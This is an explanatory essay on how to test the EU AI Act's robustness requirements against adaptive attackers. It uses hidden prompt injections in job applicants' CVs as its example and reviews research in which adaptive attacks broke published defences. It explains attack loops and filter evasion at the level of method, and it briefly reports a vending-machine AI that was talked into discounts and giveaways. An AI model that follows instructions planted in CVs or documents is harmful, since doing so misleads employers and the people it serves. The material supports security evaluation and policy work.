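# Testing legal robustness requirements for AI against adaptive attackers

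## What the law asks for and why adaptive attackers make it hard to test

Legal robustness requirements for AI oblige companies to build AI systems that keep working properly under errors, unusual conditions and deliberate attack. The main examples are in the EU AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

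The Act's fullest set of product rules applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety parts of products that already need approval, such as machinery (Annex I). Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must make it resilient against outsiders who try to manipulate it. The Act doesn't specify how hard a tester must try to manipulate the system before the provider may call it resilient.

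### A CV with a hidden instruction

Software that reads and ranks job applications is on the Annex III list. Suppose an employer uses such software, built on a large language model, and an applicant adds a line to their CV telling the model to rate them highly. The model can read the line, but a human reader cannot see it.

Some applicants do hide instructions to AI in their CVs. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found an instruction to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's CV only because he had reformatted the document. Recruiters in the Czech Republic, where the Act applies, describe the same practice in Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026).

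*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding hidden text meant to sway the screening in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. In the older of the study's two collections, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% by late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, but this refers to the number of such CVs rather than their share, and the number grew along with the number of applications. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose, on ethical grounds, not to test whether the hidden text worked.

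The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model reads so that the model acts for the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary for the US standards agency NIST, explains that the attack works because the application combines an outsider's text with the designer's instructions and gives the model both together. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user gets a model to do something that its safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals, should prevent, for instance to help with a weapon. The job applicant wants only a better rating, not forbidden content. "Adversarial example" is an older and broader term for an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model makes a mistake. The classic case is a stop sign with a few changes that make an image classifier mistake it for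 a speed limit sign.

Over 90% of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found consisted of keywords, such as skills the applicant may not have, rather than instructions. They count hidden keywords as prompt injection too, though these fit the definition of an adversarial example better. They ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two, designed to spot explicit instructions, caught seven and five of the 100. The third caught 87, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms was correct. A provider could therefore truthfully report a good defence against hidden instructions and still miss nearly everything that applicants try.

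To rule this out, a test needs a threat model that states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can access. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model for CVs, the attacker is an applicant who wants a better result without a human noticing, has full control over the document, and knows that employers use automated screening. The applicant does not know how the particular system works and cannot try things out on it. Those limits seem fair for one person applying for one job, but they are less convincing for applicants as a group. Kingery quotes one of the researchers on the video tutorials and free templates now in circulation, and whoever writes a template can refine it on any software they can get.

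The attack budget is the effort that a test allows the attacker, in attempts, hours, money, computing power, knowledge and access. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked targets, on which the attacker succeeds, and it means very little unless the attack budget and threat model are reported with it. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines success for attacks on recruitment software. The paper's software sorts candidates into "no match", "potential match" and "strong match", and an attack succeeds if it lifts a candidate into a higher class than the same CV got without the attack. For GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, the success rate ranged from 6.6% to 97.5% depending on which of four kinds of hidden text the CV contained.

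### Average case and worst case

Accuracy is an average, so a tester can estimate it by drawing a random sample of ordinary CVs, comparing the software's verdicts with the right ones and counting the errors. If the software errs on 50 of 1,000 CVs, its true error rate very probably lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%, as long as future CVs resemble the sample. Even this is difficult in recruitment, because people disagree about the right verdict. Mu and colleagues asked three annotators with hiring experience to sort 61 pairs of jobs and candidates into the three classes, and all three agreed on 20. The method is still sound, and a larger sample narrows the margin.

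An attacker breaks the condition that future inputs resemble the sample. The applicant with the hidden line chose it because it makes the software err. Let L(x) = 1 if the software gets CV x wrong and L(x) = 0 otherwise. The average-case error is the mean of L(x) over ordinary CVs. Let A(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the threat model permits. The worst-case error is the mean, over the same CVs, of the largest value that L takes in A(x), so a CV counts as an error if even one permitted alteration makes the software err. The same product can have an average-case error of 5% and a worst-case error of 100%.

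On the 19 pairs that all three annotators had rejected, the models in the study by Mu and colleagues rejected the candidate 94.7% of the time without an attack. Under attack, the models moved 42.2% of these candidates up to a potential or strong match. The subset is tiny and the models date from 2025, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show how much results with and without attacks can differ for the same software and CVs. The 42.2% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, so the worst case was higher.

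Nobody can compute the worst case for a language model directly, because A(x) contains every text an applicant might hide. Testers have to search A(x) for attacks, and the result depends on how well they search. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a different tester or a larger budget might have found it. The measured success rate is therefore at best a lower bound on the true worst case, whereas a sample of ordinary CVs gives an estimate with a margin of error in both directions.

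In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten equally qualified candidates after adding one sentence of self-promotion to a single CV. That candidate moved up in 7.4% to 86.2% of rounds, depending on the model and on which of two sentences was added. The advantage shrank as more candidates' CVs included the sentence, and on the more easily swayed model it had almost disappeared once about 80% did. The researchers fixed both sentences in advance, so applicants could not try again with a different one, and left adaptive attacks to future work.

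An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes the attack to beat it. A collection of last year's attacks is therefore a poor test of whether a defence can stop such an attacker. A filter can catch every CV in the collection and still fail on the first applicant who words the instruction differently.

Researchers once kept this problem manageable by limiting the attacker. In the standard exercise with image classifiers, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so A(x) had a clear boundary and researchers could compare defences on equal terms. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that language models have removed the boundary, since any text might cause a failure. With jailbreaks,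 testers also have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and they often leave that to another language model, which an attack can fool as well. Recruitment software is easier to judge, because anyone can see whether a candidate's rating went up. The paper also records a more hopeful view, that several imperfect defences together may give enough security in practice, though a buyer or regulator would still need a test to find out whether they do.

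### How EU product law turns a requirement into a check

The AI Act follows a pattern that the EU uses for many products, from toys to lifts. It has four steps.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets the essential requirement for resistance to attack. It will apply to Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), lawmakers deliberately kept such requirements abstract and left the detail to technical standards.

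The detail comes from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission, the EU's executive, requests and later cites in the EU's Official Journal. For AI, the Commission turned to two standardisation organisations, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that their joint committee brings together experts from industry, society and academia, and that the request covers ten areas, including cybersecurity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says that standards need clear criteria that an assessor can verify, and that a document containing only guidance cannot serve the purpose. It also says that a standard may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. The people drafting these standards therefore have to be precise about a property that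 they may have no uniform way to measure.

A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that its system meets the requirements. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers those requirements. Where it applies, it shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short, as the European Commission notes. Providers may demonstrate compliance in some other way, but then they lose this advantage. The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It deals with quality management, and the cybersecurity standard is still a draft.

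If that standard has a weak test, a provider that passes it will still get the presumption. A figure in a technical document, or its absence, may then matter more than the wording of the Act. This is one reason to care who writes these documents and how openly. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in the process.

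The last step is conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law before it goes on sale. Article 43, whose text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, lets providers of biometric systems who have applied harmonised standards either check their own work, which the Act calls internal control, or bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. For recruitment software the Act provides for internal control alone, so the company that sells the CV reader assesses it itself.

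### What a testable requirement has to state

The word "resilient" is too vague to test on its own. For two competent testers to reach the same verdict on the same software, the requirement has to state the threat model, the attack budget, who does the testing, the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as a pass) and how long that result stays valid. A requirement for the CV reader, with invented numbers, might have an outside tester play an applicant who knows what defences the software has. The tester takes 200 unsuitable CVs and may try up to 500 altered versions of each. The software passes if no more than two of the 200 candidates reach the shortlist, and the pass lasts for one year or until the provider changes the model.

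The acceptance criterion also needs to cover ordinary applicants, because software that rejects everyone would pass the test above with a perfect score. The strongest combination of defences that Mu and colleagues tried cut the attack success rate by 26.3 percentage points on average, but also cut the share of honest candidates whom the software accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%. A provider under pressure to pass a security test could easily make that trade without telling the employer.

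The period of validity is just as easy to underrate. In the same experiments, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini succeeded about 95% of the time when the model ran with minimal reasoning and about 20% of the time when it reasoned at length. A provider might change that one setting to save money. Companies that supply models over the internet also update them without notice, as Rando and colleagues complain, so a recruitment product can change without its provider knowing.

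The threat model and the acceptance criterion depend heavily on the product, so a general law can probably do little more than require someone to write them down. Lawmakers and standards bodies could settle questions about the other elements for many products at once. They could decide how much effort a test should allow the attacker, and in what units to measure it. They could also decide whether the provider or someone with no stake in the result should carry out the attack, and whether the provider must test again on a set date, after a change to the system, or when a better attack becomes known.

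## Twelve published defences attacked again

A provider that wants its CV reader to resist hidden instructions can choose from many defences published by researchers and companies, usually with a test in which hardly any attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences again, choosing and tuning the attack to suit each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve. Under the new attacks, the rates were above 90% for most of them. The paper later appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Its team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders.

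### The defences and the attacks

Four of the defences are filters, separate models that screen text for signs of an attack: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The team tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection.

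All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, sees what the defended system does with it, scores the result and uses the score to write a better text. The team used four versions:

- Gradient attacks calculate from the model's internals which changes of wording would help most. The team considers them unreliable on language models and used one only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case.
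- In the search attack, a language model keeps a pool of promising attempts and writes variations on them, with up to 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

These figures describe the resources the team used, not what it considered a fair limit for an attacker. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

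The search attack was tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has tampered with. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The "fixed attack" is a standard text that comes with the benchmark, and the last column covers only the cases where the search attack succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
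|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The search attack succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, which had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The Data Sentinel result is not directly comparable, because the attacker had to make the model do a different classification task from the one the user set. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

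The fixed attack's success rate against Spotlighting depended on the underlying model. It was 28% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, above the "near zero" of the headline, and only 1% on MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign already resisted such attacks, which succeeded 5% of the time without Spotlighting, so Spotlighting contributed very little to the low figure.

### Why the first tests came out so well

Many of the original tests replayed a fixed set of attack texts that had worked on earlier models. The team's results for GPT-5 Mini show how little such a test can reveal. The fixed attack never succeeded on this model, with no defence or with any of the seven in the table, so a developer could have added any of them and truthfully reported a perfect score. But the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

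*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison for seven of the twelve defences on a small open model and also concluded that a defence chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail once the attacker adapts. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, note that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected beforehand. In their own 21 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time on its first turn, before it had seen how the defender responds.

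A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful as a quick check after an update, and a failure reveals a weakness. Passing shows that the defence recognises attacks its developer could have looked up. Some developers also train the defence on such attacks, which makes the test even more similar to the training material.

Other developers did run an attack program, but usually a general one with little compute. GCG, the best-known gradient-based program, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so a thorough run needs a lot of compute. Even a thorough run may be a weak test. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that on a small open model GCG did about as well when it picked its changes at random as when it followed the gradient.

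The remaining fault was that hardly anyone designed the attack for the defence being tested. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured what this omission can hide in a smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, presented at the language-technology conference NAACL. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on two small open models with 100 cases. The attacker knew everything about the model and the defence, and needed about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to optimise each attack string. The optimised attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence, although on one of the two models the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence at all.

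One of the eight defences rejects text that reads like gibberish, as optimised strings often do. Strings that Zhan and colleagues optimised without accounting for this filter succeeded 24% of the time on one model and 22% on the other, while strings designed to get past it succeeded 76% and 61% of the time. A tester who tried only the first kind would have rated the filter as fairly good.

The study has limits. On 16 longer cases from AgentDojo, the adaptive attacks succeeded only 31% and 44% of the time against the two defences tried. The researchers also did not test any defences in combination.

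### The same mistake with image classifiers

The same problem had already appeared with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. An attack on a classifier normally uses the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. These seven defences made the gradient useless or misleading but left the classifier's weaknesses in place, so standard attacks failed while attacks designed for the defence still worked. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the paper was presented at a conference only three months after the one where the defences appeared.

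Many developers responded by using five typical symptoms of obfuscated gradients as a checklist, and took the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the checklist misses some cases. Other developers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose developers had done so, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. This matters for any law that lets providers test themselves, because these developers knew they should test adaptively and tried to, but still missed the attacks that worked.

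In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It is probably the closest the field has had to a standard test. AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. It needs about as much computation as developers were already using on average. Badly tuned attacks had often made defences look more robust than they were. AutoAttack removed that problem and let researchers compare defences using the same test.

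But AutoAttack is a fixed suite, so it has no attacks designed for defences that appeared after it. The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for this. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covers more than 120 defended models and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, which may come from another attack. AutoAttack also depends on the limit on pixel changes, which has no counterpart in text. A standard could still require a fixed suite like this as a minimum, as long as passing it doesn't count as proof of resistance.

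### How far the results apply to real products

Nasr and colleagues are among the most experienced attackers in the field. Their search attack saw the filters' confidence scores, and their reinforcement learning attacker was given the paper describing each defence. An ordinary applicant has none of these advantages. But knowing the defence mattered less than one might expect. Against MELON on one open model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. The competitors in the human contest didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, yet they collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

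Being able to test attacks on the target matters much more. Hofer and colleagues tested commercial models with unchanged attack strings that had worked on a small open model. Fewer than 2% succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With direct access to GPT-5 and a modest search, the success rate was still only about 5%, but at least one of four attempts worked on 30% of the tasks. A single applicant who can't test attacks on the software is therefore a far weaker attacker than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though a template writer with access to the software may not be.

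Attackers can also increasingly buy skill in the form of AI models. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the model found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than human contestants had. Few others could copy it, because training it took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. But general-purpose models are becoming capable attackers without such training.

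Some of the twelve were research prototypes that no careful company would rely on alone, but Model Armor is a commercial product, and contests against commercial models have produced similar results. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 464 people make 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

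Combining defences may help less than hoped. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got past several filters at once, but they give no separate figures for this. For image classifiers, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that a combination of weak defences was not much harder to beat than its individual parts.

The strongest objection is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker gets through, because it makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their study wasn't designed to measure it. The table provides some evidence. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the median number of queries only from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped the attack altogether in 29% of cases, but the agent also completed barely half as many ordinary tasks. In the human contest,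 MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Such shares depend heavily on who takes part, and they rose with some other defences, but a 28-fold drop probably reflects a real effect.

The same contest can yield a success rate of 0.4% or 100%, depending on whether one measures the share of submissions that succeeded or whether any succeeded at all. A provider would naturally quote the lower figure. For a CV reader that handles thousands of applications, the higher figure may matter more, since every applicant could reuse one working template.

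### Defences that have held up better

OpenAI also used GPT-Red for defence. It trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other, then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks GPT-Red produced. This approach has a good precedent. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only adversarial training that made image classifiers meaningfully more robust was the type that generates new attacks throughout training. In a new exercise modelled on a public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. Attacks that people had written for the contest all failed.

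That second result comes from a fixed set of old attacks, so it deserves no more trust than the original claims for the twelve defences. The first is more impressive because GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI ran the test on its own model. On types of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved".

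Google DeepMind's results from November 2026 support that caution. Fewer than 1% of the successful attacks from the public contest worked when researchers replayed them against recent Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues then built a new attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents and gave it up to 320 queries per case (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). It succeeded in 34% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, and in 99% against the three open models.

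The setting somewhat favoured the attacker. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and asked for harmless actions, so the model couldn't rely on recognising harm. The number of queries and the quality of the attacker also made a large difference. With 150 queries instead of 320, the success rate against Gemini 4 Argon was 13%. With weaker models as the attacker, it was between zero and about 3%, so a tester using last year's model could have honestly reported near-perfect resistance.

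Another approach enforces rules in ordinary software around the model instead of relying on the model's judgement. CaMeL has the agent fix its plan before reading any untrusted text, so that the text cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out because, by construction, the designs would have blocked their attacks in most scenarios. They also noted that the designs suit only some tasks.

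Evidence from adaptive attacks on these designs is still thin. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This was one handmade attack on one small model, and the researchers didn't try a stronger, optimised attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine ways of keeping secrets. The only one to withstand it was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

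These designs work where a programmer can specify in advance what the software must not do, such as email a stranger or print a password. They help much less with the CV reader. Its maker can restrict the software to giving a rating, but the rating has to depend on what the applicant wrote, and no simple rule can distinguish an undeserved "strong match" from a deserved one.

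## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will soon require the maker of the CV reader to make it resist attack, although researchers do not yet have a defence that reliably stops an adaptive attacker. The article has five short paragraphs and sets no numerical requirements.

### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

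Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity, and the Act places resistance to attack under cybersecurity. The Commission could treat the attack success rate as one of the other metrics, but nothing clearly obliges it to.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't require the provider to declare an attack success rate as well. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare the Article's wording with machine learning research. They point out that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy on altered inputs, so the choice of accuracy metric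 affects how robust a product looks. They call the possible abuse of this choice "robustness hacking".

In an invented example, the CV reader sorts 1,000 CVs perfectly into 100 suitable and 900 unsuitable candidates. Then 50 of the unsuitable candidates add hidden text, and 45 of them reach the shortlist. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 95.5%, but the attack success rate is 90%, and nearly a third of the shortlisted candidates are unsuitable.

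Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Recruitment software could create such a loop if it learned from the careers of people it had recommended.

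Paragraph 5 deals with attack. Systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must address five things:

- Data poisoning, which manipulates the data used to train the model.
- Model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training.
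- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.
- "Model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that let an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI.

Article 15's list of attacks doesn't name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the Act's description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

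The list covers only "AI specific vulnerabilities", which the Act doesn't define. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. A hidden instruction to rate the candidate highly meets this test because a simple keyword counter would ignore it, but hidden keywords don't because they would fool the counter too. On this reading, hidden keywords, the most common trick in real CVs, fall under the general duty to resist attack but outside the list of specific measures.

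### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues read the robustness requirement in paragraph 4 as covering accidental problems, such as a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, and the cybersecurity requirement in paragraph 5 as covering deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers call resistance to attack "adversarial robustness", so a paper with "robustness" in its title may be about the Act's cybersecurity duty. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines also counted resilience to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act.

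The division is hard to apply to language models. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, one sentence of self-promotion could move a candidate up the ranking. If an applicant writes such a sentence in good faith, the software has made an error, and paragraph 4 applies. If another applicant copies the sentence from a template because it sways the model, it is an attack, and paragraph 5 applies.

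*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar case from outside the high-risk rules. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The customers were entitled to talk to the machine, so it is unclear whether they would count as unauthorised third parties under the Act. A job applicant is likewise entitled to submit a CV. A court would probably ask whether anyone had authorised the manipulation rather than the submission, but the Act's wording leaves room for argument.

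The classification matters because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty is slightly stricter for errors, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults in its own product than over what outsiders do. Their reading is better than the opposite one, which is that the duty is stricter for attacks because "as possible" excuses a provider that has done all it can and "resilient" alone does not. Paragraph 5 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which makes an absolute duty to resist attacks unlikely. Neither phrase specifies how much effort a tester should make.

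Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attack. This complicates testing, because keeping a team that attacks the product before each release is arguably an organisational measure.

### Consistent performance and complete systems

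The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure consistency by a metric's variance over time. By that measure, a system that reads CVs and fails against 90% of attacks every month could count as consistent, because its variance is zero. A consistency requirement therefore does little to ensure robustness without a required level of performance.

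A product's resistance to adaptive attackers can fall while the product stays the same, a difficulty that variance can't resolve. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that if a provider tested with a weak attacker and left the product unchanged, the product's real resistance could collapse as better attackers became available. The provider could fairly claim that its software had performed consistently and that only the attackers had changed. The Act's provisions on monitoring and modifying products after sale address part of this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They find this assumption workable for conventional AI but fragile for agents that act on their own.

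The Act also regulates complete systems, while research mostly tests models alone. A system that ranks CVs might include a text extractor, a filter, a prompt, the model and the screen where a recruiter sees the ranking. According to Nolte and colleagues, the provider has to assess each component separately and then combine the results.

Testing a product's filter and model separately can't replace an attack on the whole product, because separate results don't show how often both fail on the same text. Suppose the filter misses 10% of a set of attack texts and the model obeys 10% of the same set. If the two fail independently, 1% of the texts get past both, but if they fail on the same texts, 10% do. An adaptive attacker looks for texts that get past both. Nolte and colleagues recommend a formal description of how to evaluate an entire system, including how its protective measures depend on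 one another.

Many makers of recruitment software will rent a model from another company and know little about how it works internally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gives these software makers some help. The amended Article 25 requires the supplier of a model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Authorities can now fine companies that ignore this duty. However, the law leaves the details of the access to the contract, and a small software company may have little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

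### Standards for particular uses

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that nobody can test a system for robustness without first specifying which aspect of its performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For instance, a self-driving car needs protection against deliberate manipulation, but a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

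Two studies used similar neural networks to look for disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, the researchers were concerned about manipulated images, so they ran six attack programs at three strengths each. In the second, the researchers trained a model to recognise signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it would work elsewhere. Both teams used the same measure of performance, but neither test could have replaced the other.

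Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose layered standards. General standards would set out shared principles and terms. Field-specific standards would list the changes that systems in each field are likely to face and point to suitable tests. The standards organisations would also keep a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, and providers could contribute new methods to it between official updates.

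The proposal responds to a tension in the EU's plans. The Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of requirements for all sectors, but in its formal request for standards, the Commission expects at least a range of technical options from which providers can choose according to their system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that the robustness standards planned in 2025 would be specific enough to meet that request.

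The proposal is convincing for accidental failures, because a field such as radiology can list most of the ways its images vary. It works less well against attackers, who have an incentive to look for something that isn't on the list. The repository could spread news of a new attack quickly, but its contents would be for information only. A provider that followed the official standard would keep the presumption of conformity even if the repository contained an attack that broke its product. Tamponi and colleagues also treat accidents and attacks together as robustness, whereas in the Act's scheme attacks would belong to the separate cybersecurity standard, the draft prEN 18282.

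### How Articles 8 and 9 limit the duty

Articles 8 and 9 of the Act soften Article 15. Under Article 8, the provider's duty depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life, but it allows some risk to remain if that risk is acceptable, and it lets the provider balance the Act's requirements against one another. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't demand complete resistance, since nobody can foresee every attack or guarantee protection even against a known one.

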